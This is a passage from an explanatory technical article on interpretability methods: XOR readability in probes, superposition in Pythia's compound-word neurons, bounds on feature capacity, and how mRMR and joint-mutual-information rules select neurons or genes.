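Replies to the post suggest limits on how far the result extends. In one commenter's similar experiment on a different model with product reviews, probes read the two separate features with more than 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which is no better than predicting OR. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model anyone mentioned, another commenter found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. A commenter also proved that making every possible XOR of n features linearly readable takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, enough for all the XORs of at most 24 features. The model may therefore make many XORs of pairs linearly readable, but it can't do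 this for every XOR of all the features it represents.

The result is partly reassuring for univariate rankings. A linear probe's average output is a weighted sum of the units' average activations, so if a probe on the whole layer decodes an XOR perfectly, at least one unit must have a nonzero mean difference for that label. A ranking could pick up some of this signal, but it is probably weak in any one unit. Marks sorted the directions in the data by how much the activations vary along them. The word "not" and the name "Alice" showed up in the first and third directions, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

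### Why a model might contain XORs it doesn't use

Something the model learns in training makes the XOR readable. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect whether a statement contained "not" and whether it contained "Alice", but they predicted the XOR of the two no more accurately than OR would.

One reply to the post proposes that the model represents A slightly differently when B is present. The average activations for the four combinations of A and B are four points in space. If A always shifts the activations by the same amount, the points form a flat parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If B changes the effect of A even slightly, one corner can move out of the plane, so that the points form a thin pyramid. A linear probe can then split them into any two groups, including by XOR, as long as the noise is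 small. This can happen even if the model doesn't compute the XOR for any purpose.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows in detail how this can happen in a small network. The network receives 100 yes/no inputs, of which only three are active at a time, and must compute for every pair of inputs whether both are active (the AND function). There are 4,950 pairs but only 1,000 neurons, so neurons have to be used for more than one pair.

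Newgas found that each trained neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in what looks like a random pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. The table shows each group's activations, ignoring the other inputs. Each sum includes a constant of 0.05, and the network replaces negative sums with 0.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Both weights positive | Only weight 1 positive | Only weight 2 positive | Both weights negative |
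|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any label for the four rows. Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the two middle groups and multiplying the result by 4 gives AND. XOR is 20/3 times the sum of the two middle groups, minus 40/3 times the last group, so it can be read from the same neurons even though the network was trained only to compute AND.

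The mean difference for XOR depends on the cut-off at zero. In the first group, where the activation never reaches the cut-off, the average activation is 0.15 whether or not exactly one input is active, so the mean difference is zero. In the middle groups it is 0.05, half of the largest mean difference for input 1 alone. Other active inputs add noise larger than this, so no single neuron detects XOR well, and the network has to average over many neurons.

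The toy model also suggests why probes generalise. Reading input 1 takes a total weight of at most 4 for each group of neurons, compared with 40/3 for XOR. When the readout divides each total among the neurons in the group, the sum of the squared weights is about 12 times as large for XOR. Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours input 1 when a probe could use either direction. Newgas notes that a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights can reverse this effect in some settings.

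Newgas had suggested in an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND* (2025), that the XOR of two inputs can become readable even if the inputs are unrelated. A network that computes AND for two separate sets of inputs may use all its neurons for both, because this averages out more noise. That could explain pairs as unrelated as "true" and "banana". But Newgas notes that no one had found a solid example of such a circuit in a real language model. The circuit also depends on few inputs being active at once. When ten or more of 100 inputs were active, the network tended to learn cruder solutions, including one that merely adds the two inputs.

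### Could the probe be computing the XOR itself?

A linear probe on two XOR neurons fails, and a nonlinear probe is hard to interpret because it can compute the XOR itself. Suppose one neuron responds to "Alice" and another to "not". A nonlinear probe could use them to predict the XOR perfectly even if the model never combines them, so its success would only show that the model represents each feature. Mutual information has the same problem because it places no limit on how complicated the decoding can be. Even the unprocessed input has maximal mutual information with the XOR, since its words determine the XOR.

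This objection is fairly strong if the aim is to find what the model represents. When the label is the XOR of the "Alice" and "not" neurons, a univariate ranking that leaves out both is arguably correct, because neither neuron represents that XOR.

The objection doesn't justify a ranking's failure to detect suppressors, though. A probe that subtracts one activation from another computes a single weighted sum, which every neuron in the next layer can also compute.

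It is also weaker when the model needs the XOR. The truth of one of Marks's statements is itself an XOR, since a statement is true if exactly one of two things holds: the city is in the named country, or the statement contains "not". Suppose that one neuron responds to each of these. On a balanced dataset, both neurons have a score of zero for truth. A later neuron that fires only when both are active would be enough to combine them, because

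a₁ XOR a₂ = a₁ + a₂ − 2 × max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

A univariate ranking for truth would miss the two earlier neurons. A researcher can reasonably ignore them when looking only for where the model represents truth, but needs them to explain how the model works out the truth.

Using only linear probes doesn't show whether the model uses an XOR either, since Marks's linear probes could decode XORs with no apparent use. Intervening on the neurons is a better test. If the model relies on the XOR of two neurons, switching off either one reverses its answer whenever that neuron was active, which is half the time in the balanced case. Switching off neurons one at a time would therefore reveal an XOR pair that a univariate ranking misses, although it can overlook redundant neurons.

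## The "social security" neurons in Pythia

If each feature had its own neuron, a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent at most 4,096 features, but ordinary text has many more properties that are useful to detect. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats each feature as a direction, a list of how much the feature adds to each neuron's activation. With more features than neurons, these directions can't all be at right angles, so a probe that reads one feature also picks up some of the others. This unwanted signal is called interference.

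Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues reported what they believed was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Their example is a set of three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security".

### Probing for 21 compound words

Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that early layers combine such tokens into more useful units. They expected superposition here because there are so many common phrases.

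The researchers began with the thousand most common two-word phrases in a large collection of text. They discarded phrases in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 30% or more, then picked 21 by hand whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room".

For each phrase, the dataset has up to 10,000 passages of 24 tokens. For "social security", the target is 2,000 passages that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in "social" followed by another word, and 4,000 that end in "security" preceded by another word. The probe uses only the activations at the last token.

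These negative examples make it hard for a neuron to score well by detecting just one of the two words. A neuron that fires on every "security" would fire on 2,000 positive and 4,000 negative examples, for a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that fires whenever the previous word was "social" would get the same score.

For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless found many neurons that individually separated the two classes almost perfectly, so ranking neurons one at a time appears to work completely on this dataset.

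### What else activates these neurons

When Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, they found that one neuron in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant") and many other unrelated phrases. The probing dataset couldn't have shown this, because every negative example contains one of the two words in the target phrase.

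Looking at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't solve the problem either. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would probably conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

The three "social security" neurons are in the same layer. Each is usually more active on "social security" than on phrases containing only one of the words, but each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. When Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

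A simplified calculation shows why adding the neurons' activations helps. Suppose each of the three neurons fires with a strength of 1 on one phrase in a thousand, and the phrases that activate them are unrelated except that "social security" activates all three. A detector using one neuron would nearly always be wrong when it fired. But only about one other phrase in a billion would activate all three, so a threshold between 2 and 3 on the total would reject almost everything else. Real activations vary in strength, which makes the separation less clean.

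The same neurons can look redundant or complementary depending on the negative examples. One neuron is nearly enough on the probing dataset, so the other two look like copies of it. But the three have different false alarms on ordinary text, so a researcher who used the probing dataset to delete duplicates could easily remove neurons that help detect the phrase.

Three neurons may also be too few. Gurnee and colleagues found that one to five neurons in a layer usually stood out for a phrase, but F1 scores stayed high throughout the top 50. As they allowed a probe more neurons, its loss (a penalty that also counts how confident the probe is in its errors) fell until a certain number of neurons, then levelled off. They suggest that this number may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the phrase.

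### Five features in two neurons

In a simplified example, a layer has only two neurons, and every text has exactly one of five equally common features. The features are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, so that a feature at angle θ gives neuron 1 an activation of cos θ and neuron 2 an activation of sin θ.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mean difference, neuron 1 | Mean difference, neuron 2 | Best F1 from one neuron |
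|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −1.01 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −1.01 | −0.73 | 0.67 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.39 | −1.19 | 1.00 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but a probe on one neuron can still detect three of the features perfectly. For example, the feature at 0 degrees activates neuron 1 more than any other feature does, so a single threshold isolates it.

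The feature at 144 degrees is harder. A univariate ranking puts neuron 1 first, with a mean difference of −1.01, but the feature at 216 degrees gives neuron 1 the same activation. The best threshold on neuron 1 therefore accepts both features, with precision 1/2, recall 1 and F1 0.67. Neuron 2 does no better alone, because its activation of 0.59 lies between the values for two other features.

A linear probe on both neurons can compute

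−0.81a₁ + 0.59a₂

This sum is 1 for the feature at 144 degrees, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the circle and −0.81 for the other two features. A threshold of 0.65 therefore separates the feature perfectly from the other four.

Both of these neurons have a clear mean difference, unlike the neurons in an XOR code, and each is informative alone, unlike a suppressor. A univariate ranking could still miss the pair in a larger layer. If the layer also contained a copy of neuron 1, the copy's mean difference of −1.01 would rank it above neuron 2. The top two would then be neuron 1 and its copy, and the F1 would remain at 0.67.

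The code works because only one feature is present at a time. If the features at 144 and 0 degrees were both present, their activations would add, and the probe would miss the feature because its sum would be only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this "simultaneous" interference from the "alternating" kind, in which another feature is present and the one of interest is absent. Alternating interference is easier to handle because a threshold can reject the weaker signal. If features occur independently with probability p, the frequency of alternating interference is roughly proportional to p, while that of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Superposition therefore does less harm when features are rare.

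Two-word phrases are an ideal case, because a text can end in only one of them at any given token. To detect that a text is in French, however, a model may have to collect many small pieces of evidence, so there is a smaller gap between "present" and "absent" in which to set a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues think this may be one reason they found neurons that seem dedicated to a single language.

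The circle also predicts what the weights should look like. Suppose a later step has to turn the two activations back into five outputs, with 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest, by adding a constant to a weighted sum and replacing negative results with 0. For n features, the squared radius of the circle must be

1 / (1 − cos(360°/n))

With five features, the squared radius is 1.45 and the constant is −0.45. With 100 features, they are about 507 and −506. Packing in more features this way requires larger weights and a more negative constant.

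Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's layers, which fits the idea that early layers use more superposition. This evidence is indirect because their circle describes how a model might store features rather than how neurons compute them. They also acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

### Is the five-feature code synergistic?

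Mutual information ranks the two neurons the other way round. One text in five has the feature at 144 degrees, so the label has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Neuron 1 provides 0.32 bits, because its activation is the same for that feature and the one at 216 degrees. Neuron 2 has a different activation for each of the five features, so it provides all 0.72 bits, and neuron 1 adds no further information.

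By this measure the code has no synergy, and neuron 1 is redundant. But for a linear probe, neither neuron is enough alone, and the two together are perfect. Whether the code counts as synergistic therefore depends on which readout the researcher allows.

To use neuron 2 alone, a readout has to output "yes" only when the activation is between two limits, such as 0.3 and 0.77. A linear probe can't do this because it has only one threshold, but it is probably the better guide to what the next layer can use in one step.

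Even with no limit on the readout, neuron 1 becomes useful again if the activations are slightly noisy. If each activation had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the two-limit rule on neuron 2 would misclassify about 10% of texts, while the linear probe on both neurons would misclassify about 2.5%.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a smaller example of the same dependence. One feature adds 1 to an activation and another subtracts 1 from it. A linear readout cannot explain more than half of the variance in either feature, but a readout that replaces negative values with 0 explains nearly all of it if both features are rare. A poor result from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

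### Superposition, union or conjunction?

If the best probe on one neuron does badly and a probe on several neurons does well, the feature may be in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that there are other explanations.

The feature may be a union of narrower features. Researchers found separate neurons that respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete, such as baseball and basketball players. If five sports were equally common and each had its own neuron, each neuron would detect only a fifth of athletes. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.2 and its F1 0.33, while the five neurons together could detect every athlete.

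It may also be a conjunction of several broader features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. If each property were true of half the people in a dataset, independently of the others, each neuron alone would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. A linear probe that required all three to be active could still get a perfect score.

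These codes involve composition, which means building a feature from other features that have their own meaning. Olah (2023) had distinguished composition from superposition in *Distributed Representations*, a note on the older idea that a group of neurons can represent something together.

The test that Gurnee and colleagues suggest is to count how many of the selected neurons are active when the feature is present.

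| Code | One neuron alone | Active when the feature is present | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | high precision, low recall | usually one neuron | little outside the feature |
| Conjunction | low precision, high recall | all the neurons | other cases of one broader property |
| Superposition | low precision, high recall | all the neurons | unrelated features |

The "social security" neurons pass this test in that all three tend to be active on the phrase, which is evidence against a union. But the test can't distinguish superposition from a conjunction. Precision and recall can't either, because the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which fits both explanations.

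The simplest conjunction would be one neuron that detects "social" and another that detects "security". The dataset rules this out, because such neurons would fire on thousands of the negative examples. The long lists of unrelated phrases also make a conjunction less plausible. Still, "unrelated" is a human judgement, and a neuron's phrases might share a property no one has thought of. Even the sport neurons were less specific than they first appeared. They responded to their sports in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to things associated with Canada.

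Finding polysemantic neurons also doesn't prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, and each feature's direction lies at 45 degrees to both neurons. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues also describe small networks that develop polysemantic neurons despite having enough neurons to give each feature its own, because several features happen to start on the same neuron and training leaves them there.

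To test whether individual neurons were better predictors than arbitrary directions, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by random matrices, which replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The best 50 real neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 mixtures. This is good evidence that individual neurons matter in how Pythia encodes these words, although the researchers note that the task was easy and that other clues in the text might have helped the mixtures.

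They argue from plausibility that there are more features than neurons. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognise the names of more people than that. I see no obvious flaw in this argument about the model as a whole, but it doesn't establish how many features share the layer with the "social security" code. Shi and colleagues point out that the compound-word study didn't try to count them.

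### How many features can share a layer?

Recent theory shows that the number can be very large. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many neurons, d, are necessary to store m features so that linear probes can read all of them, if at most k features are active at once. For a fixed margin of error, they prove that a number of neurons proportional to

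k² log m

is enough, and that no arrangement can manage with fewer than about

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the possible number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Increasing the number of features active at once requires many more neurons than increasing the total number of features.

The proof of the first result gives each feature a random direction, with a weight of 1/√d or −1/√d on every neuron. Two such directions usually overlap only slightly. When k features are active, their overlaps can add up, so keeping the total interference below a fixed limit requires each overlap to be k times smaller. Because overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, the number of neurons d must grow as k².

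If interference is limited to 0.5, so that a threshold can separate "present" from "absent", this construction needs about 221 × k² neurons to represent a million features, where k is the number of features active at once. That is 221 neurons if only one feature is active at a time, as with two-word phrases, and about 22,100 if ten are. A layer of 4,096 neurons, like those in Pythia 410M, could represent a million features with up to four active at once.

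A more powerful decoder could work with a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k), but it would have to search for the smallest set of features that explains the activations. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a cut-off to each linear probe doesn't give this advantage.

These limits apply when a code must work for every possible combination of k features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies codes that only have to work for nearly all random combinations. For suitable arrangements of directions, the number of features that can be active at once then rises from roughly √d to roughly d/log m. A model that tolerates occasional errors could therefore use superposition much more heavily than the worst-case limits suggest.

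The theory shows only that such codes are possible, and training may not produce them. It also assumes that the features already exist and just need to be stored, whereas Pythia's early neurons have to compute whether a phrase is present.

A univariate ranking would do very badly on the random code. Every neuron has the same absolute weight for every feature, so with one feature active at a time, all the neurons' mean differences would be nearly the same size and their order would be close to arbitrary. A probe on any three neurons would confuse a feature with about one in eight of the others, because those features would have the same signs on all three neurons. The "social security" code is much easier to find because a few neurons carry so much of the signal.

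## Choosing genes with mRMR

Researchers who study disease genes ran into the redundancy problem long before anyone ranked the neurons of a language model. Their work produced one of the most widely used remedies, minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance (mRMR). It scores a variable by its information about the label minus its overlap with the variables already chosen. This excludes most copies, but mRMR cannot detect synergy, and it sometimes ranks pure noise above a useful variable.

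### Thousands of genes and a few dozen patients

A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. A researcher with samples from several kinds of tumour can look for the genes that tell the tumours apart. According to *SVM RFE With MRMR Filter for Gene Selection* (2010), the experiments are expensive, so a study may cover tens of thousands of genes but only hundreds of samples. Many early datasets were smaller. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) lists a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 variables and 72 samples, and one covering nine classes of cancer with 9,712 variables and 60 samples.

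The usual method was univariate ranking. In 2003, Chris Ding and Hanchuan Peng pointed out that it produces highly redundant sets of genes. Genes in the same process tend to be active together, so a list of the top 50 may include many genes from one process and none from others that would also help with the diagnosis.

Ideally, a researcher would choose the set of genes that jointly carries the most information about the disease, but small samples make that joint information impossible to measure. If each gene's activity is recorded as low, medium or high, ten genes have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and 72 patients can show at most 72 of them. Two genes have only nine combinations, which leaves an average of eight patients for each. Ding and Peng therefore built their rule from quantities that involve only two variables at a time.

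### The rule and its cost

Let S be the set of variables already chosen and |S| the number of variables in it. The mRMR score of a candidate X is

I(X;Y) − (1/|S|) × Σ I(X;Z)

with the sum running over every Z in S. The first term is the relevance, which is the score a univariate ranking would use. The second is the redundancy, the average mutual information between X and the variables already chosen.

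The algorithm is a greedy forward selection:

1. Compute I(X;Y) for every variable and choose the one with the highest value.
2. Compute the mutual information between each remaining variable and the one just chosen, and add it to that variable's running total.
3. Divide each total by the number of variables chosen so far, subtract the result from the variable's relevance, and choose the variable with the highest score.
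4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k variables.

Choosing 50 neurons from a Pythia 410M layer of 4,096 would require computing 4,096 relevance values and about 200,000 overlap values for pairs of neurons. That is roughly 50 times the work of a univariate ranking, but far less than measuring all 8.4 million pairs. The overlap between two neurons doesn't depend on the label, so a researcher who looks for many features in the same texts can compute it once and reuse it.

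Ding and Peng also proposed a quotient version, which divides the relevance by the redundancy. A candidate with twice the redundancy therefore needs twice the relevance to get the same score. The quotient is unreliable when both quantities are close to zero. If a noise variable has, by chance, an estimated relevance of 0.002 bits and a redundancy of 0.001 bits, its quotient is 2, which could easily rank it above a good detector.

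*Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025), which develops the method further, states the rule for a whole set as the average relevance of its members minus the average association between pairs. The association doesn't have to be mutual information, so a researcher could instead use a measure that is easier to estimate from few samples.

Ding and Peng reported that mRMR led to significantly better classification than standard rankings on five gene-expression datasets. In 2005, Peng, Fuhui Long and Ding reported improvements with three kinds of classifier on four datasets, including data on handwritten digits, heart arrhythmia and cancer.

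The gains on small gene datasets are hard to distinguish from chance. Brown and colleagues compared nine selection rules, including mRMR and a univariate ranking, on five datasets that Peng, Long and Ding had used. They chose up to 50 genes and tested a classifier on each patient in turn after training it on all the others. On the leukaemia data, the best rule classified only three more of the 72 patients correctly than the worst. On a colon cancer dataset with 62 samples, all nine did about equally well. The rules differed most clearly on the dataset with nine classes.

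### Five neurons

A small example shows what the penalty does. Half the texts in a large set are French, and each of five neurons is either active (1) or silent (0).

| Neuron | Activation | I(X;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | matches the label, except on a random 10% of texts | 0.531 |
| B | an exact copy of A | 0.531 |
| C | matches the label, except on an independent random 20% of texts | 0.278 |
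| E | a coin toss | 0 |
| F | E XOR the label | 0 |

A univariate ranking picks A and then B, and the pair carries 0.531 bits, no more than A alone.

mRMR also starts with A (or B, since they are tied). The overlap between A and B is a full bit, because each determines the other, so B's score falls to 0.531 − 1 = −0.469. A and C disagree on 26% of texts, which gives them an overlap of 0.173 bits, and C's score is 0.278 − 0.173 = 0.105. E and F have no relevance and no overlap with A, so both score 0, as would a neuron that contained nothing but noise.

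mRMR therefore picks C second, and A and C together carry 0.636 bits. This is a real improvement in information, though it doesn't raise the accuracy of the best guess. When A and C disagree, A is more likely to be right, so a probe should follow A every time and will still be right on 90% of texts. What C adds is a better idea of when to trust A. If the two agree, A is right 97% of the time, and if they disagree, 69%.

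The best pair is E and F, which together determine the one-bit label exactly, but their mRMR scores don't distinguish them from noise. If the researcher asks for a third neuron after A and C, B scores −0.056, while E, F and any noise neurons tie for first place at 0.

### The term that mRMR leaves out

The chain rule explains these scores. The information that X carries about Y and Z together can be added up in either order:

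I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Rearranging gives

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The left side is the number of bits X would add about the label once a researcher has chosen Z. The first two terms on the right are the mRMR score when Z is the only neuron chosen. mRMR omits the third term, I(X;Z|Y), which measures the overlap between X and Z among texts with the same label. Brown and colleagues call it the conditional redundancy.

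| Candidate after A | Relevance | Overlap with A | Overlap within classes | mRMR score | Bits it really adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 | −0.469 | 0 |
| C | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| E or F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for C is exact because C's errors are independent of A's, so the two neurons overlap only through the label, which the penalty should count. B also shares A's errors, and mRMR subtracts the overlap from those shared errors too, although it doesn't reduce what B adds. B adds nothing, but its negative score ranks it below noise.

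The same mistake matters more for a suppressor neuron. In the earlier pair, one neuron responds to French and to formal writing, and the other only to formal writing. Suppose the first neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are present, and half of both the French and the non-French texts are formal. The first neuron then carries 0.5 bits of information about the label. The second has no relevance by itself and shares 0.5 bits with the first, so its mRMR score is −0.5. mRMR would therefore choose a noise neuron before the second neuron, even though the second adds 0.5 bits about the label when combined with the first.

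A univariate ranking would at least have ranked the suppressor equal to noise. Brown and colleagues observe that correlated variables can be useful together if the correlation within classes is stronger than the correlation overall. This is also why anti-correlated noise made two detectors so much better than one.

For E and F, only the missing term isn't zero. F is always the opposite of E in French texts and always the same as E in other texts, so the identity gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 bit for F once the researcher knows E. Because mRMR omits that term, it gives F a score of 0 even after choosing E.

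Brown and colleagues show that choosing variables one at a time by mRMR is not equivalent to choosing the variable that most increases the joint information about the label, contrary to what Peng, Long and Ding had argued. The two methods would make the same first addition if every pair of variables were independent within each class, but equivalence for larger sets requires further assumptions.

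### One formula for several rules

Between 1992 and 2011, researchers published at least 17 selection rules based on mutual information, most of which they had assembled by intuition. Brown and colleagues started instead from the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels, and derived the rule that increases it most at each step. This turned out to be conditional mutual information given everything already chosen. Many of the published rules are approximations to it with the form

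I(X;Y) − β × Σ I(X;Z) + γ × Σ I(X;Z|Y)

where both sums run over the chosen variables. The rules differ in how much weight they give to the total overlap (β) and to the overlap within classes (γ).

| Rule | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate ranking | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information feature selection (MIFS) | often 1 | 0 |
| mRMR | 1/\|S\| | 0 |
| Joint mutual information (JMI) | 1/\|S\| | 1/\|S\| |
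| Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE) | 1 | 1 |

Howard Yang and John Moody proposed **joint mutual information** (JMI) in 1999, before mRMR existed. Their method pairs the candidate with each chosen variable in turn and adds up the information that each pair carries about the label. Brown and colleagues show that this always ranks candidates in the same order as the formula in the table. By the identity, that formula is the average of I(X;Y|Z) over the chosen variables, where each term measures how much information about the label the candidate adds to one chosen variable.

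Suppose A and E are already in the set. F adds nothing to A and a full bit to E, so its JMI score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The other rules give these scores:

| Rule | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate ranking | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0 |
| MIFS, with β = 1 | −0.469 | 0.105 | 0 |
| mRMR | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0 |
| JMI | 0.266 | 0.191 | 0.5 |
| CIFE | 0 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Bits really added to A and E | 0 | 0.105 | 0.469 |

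Only JMI and CIFE put F first. CIFE overrates F because A already supplies about half of the bit that E and F supply together, and a formula built from pairs can't account for this. The last row gives the values for selection by full conditional mutual information, which *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) recommends.

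JMI's score for F is close to the true value only by coincidence. If the set also contained eight noise neurons, F would still add one bit when paired with E and nothing when paired with any of the other nine, so its score would fall to 0.1. Averaging over more neurons also weakens the penalty for copies. JMI already ranks B above C here, although B duplicates a neuron in the set. With the eight noise neurons added, B would score 0.478 under JMI, not far below its univariate score, and 0.431 under mRMR.

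In 2004, François Fleuret proposed conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM), which replaces the average with the minimum. A candidate's score is the least it adds to any single chosen variable. An exact copy of a chosen variable scores 0, however large the set is. But F also scores 0, because it adds nothing to A. Taking the minimum is therefore safer against redundancy, but it can miss synergy that the average might detect.

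JMI also can't detect F's value until it has chosen E, and its scores don't favour E. Starting from A, it picks C and then B, the copy, which scores 0.179. E and F come next, tied at 0 with every noise neuron. Like other greedy methods, JMI is therefore better at adding the second neuron of a synergistic pair than at finding the first.

### How much the missing term matters on real data

Brown and colleagues tested nine rules on 15 public datasets, using a classifier that labels each example by its three nearest neighbours. When they ranked the rules by accuracy on each dataset, with 1 as the best, JMI averaged 2.6, mRMR 3.6, CMIM 4.5, univariate ranking 5.4, CIFE 5.9 and MIFS 6.5. This ordering is only suggestive, because at 99% confidence JMI was better than just two of the other rules, neither of which was mRMR or univariate ranking.

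Most of the rules that did well keep the overlap terms in proportion to the relevance term. MIFS with β = 1 subtracts the sum of the overlaps, so after 20 choices it subtracts 20 penalties from one relevance term and favors variables that are unlike those already chosen, including noise. On Gisette, a handwritten-digit task from the 2003 selection contest, more than half of the variables that MIFS chose were noise, and its error rate was 42%. mRMR divides the same sum by the number of chosen variables, and its error rate was 2.9%. Univariate ranking had an error rate of 4.2%. JMI, which also includes a term for overlap within classes, had 3.5%, so that term brought no benefit on this dataset.

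Madelon, the contest's artificial dataset, gave a very different result.

| Rule | Variables chosen | Of which noise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 16 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Univariate ranking | 11 | 0 | 10.8% |
| mRMR | 17 | 14 | 35.8% |
| MIFS | 13 | 12 | 46.1% |

Brown and colleagues attribute mRMR's failure to the missing term, since Madelon's variables are informative mainly in combination. The five-neuron example suggests how this happens. Fifteen of Madelon's 20 informative variables repeat or combine others, so they overlap heavily, and each alone gives little information about the label. After the first few choices, their penalties probably exceed their relevance, and noise variables, which score about 0, rank above them.

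The univariate ranking had an error rate of 10.8%, far lower than mRMR's or the 41% of Guyon's univariate baseline. Brown and colleagues ranked variables by mutual information and used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a linear one. Their error rate is close to the 10% that Guyon obtained with only the five useful variables, so scoring variables one at a time doesn't explain most of the baseline's failure.

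Another advantage of univariate ranking in these tests was that its choices changed least when Brown and colleagues resampled the data. They recommend JMI in general, but suggest starting with a univariate ranking if there are extremely few examples. With only a handful of patients, estimates of how three variables interact are unreliable.

### mRMR on artificial neurons

Very few researchers seem to have used mRMR to choose neurons in artificial networks. The closest example is *Large Language Model Pruning* (2024), which treats removing neurons from a network as a variable selection problem, with neurons as the variables. It discusses mRMR, then describes its own method, which gives more weight to redundancy than to relevance. The method is meant to make the model smaller, so a neuron that duplicates another is a good one to remove, whatever feature it represents.

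Interpretability researchers have mostly used other methods. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection methods doesn't include mRMR. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single neurons that represent a concept, uses two baselines. One fits a separate classifier to each neuron and keeps the neuron whose classifier fits best. The other fits one classifier to all the neurons and keeps the neuron that contributes most to its predictions. Each baseline keeps only one neuron per concept, so there are no previously chosen neurons for a candidate to overlap with. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) selects sets of neurons using mapping entropy, a measure from statistical physics of how much detail a simplified description loses. This method doesn't use labels, so it has no equivalent of relevance to a feature.

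One likely reason for the neglect is that a linear probe with a penalty on its weights already accounts for overlap and doesn't require estimating mutual information between continuous activations. The mRMR rule also has a problem that is probably worse for neurons than for genes. A neuron's relevance to a yes/no label can't exceed 1 bit, but two neurons can share several bits of information unrelated to the label, and mRMR subtracts all of them.

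mRMR can fail badly on the two neurons that represented five features around a circle. Suppose a researcher is choosing neurons for the feature at 144 degrees and already has neuron 1. Neuron 2 has a relevance of 0.72 bits, but its activation determines neuron 1's, so the overlap is 1.52 bits and the mRMR score is −0.80. A copy of neuron 1 scores −1.20, so mRMR correctly ranks neuron 2 above the copy, unlike the ranking by mean difference. But a neuron of pure noise would score 0 and rank above both, even though neuron 2 adds 0.40 bits and, together with neuron 1, allows a perfect linear probe. Polysemantic neurons that share several features will often overlap in this way.

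JMI avoids the problem, since it would score neuron 2 at 0.40 and both the copy and the noise at 0. It needs more data than mRMR, because it has to estimate how two neurons and the label vary together, but text is much easier to collect than tumour samples. If a researcher sorts each neuron's activations into ten levels, two neurons and a yes/no label have 200 combinations. The language dataset of Gurnee and colleagues has 28,084 passages, an average of 140 per combination, while 72 leukaemia patients would leave most combinations empty.

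## Splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

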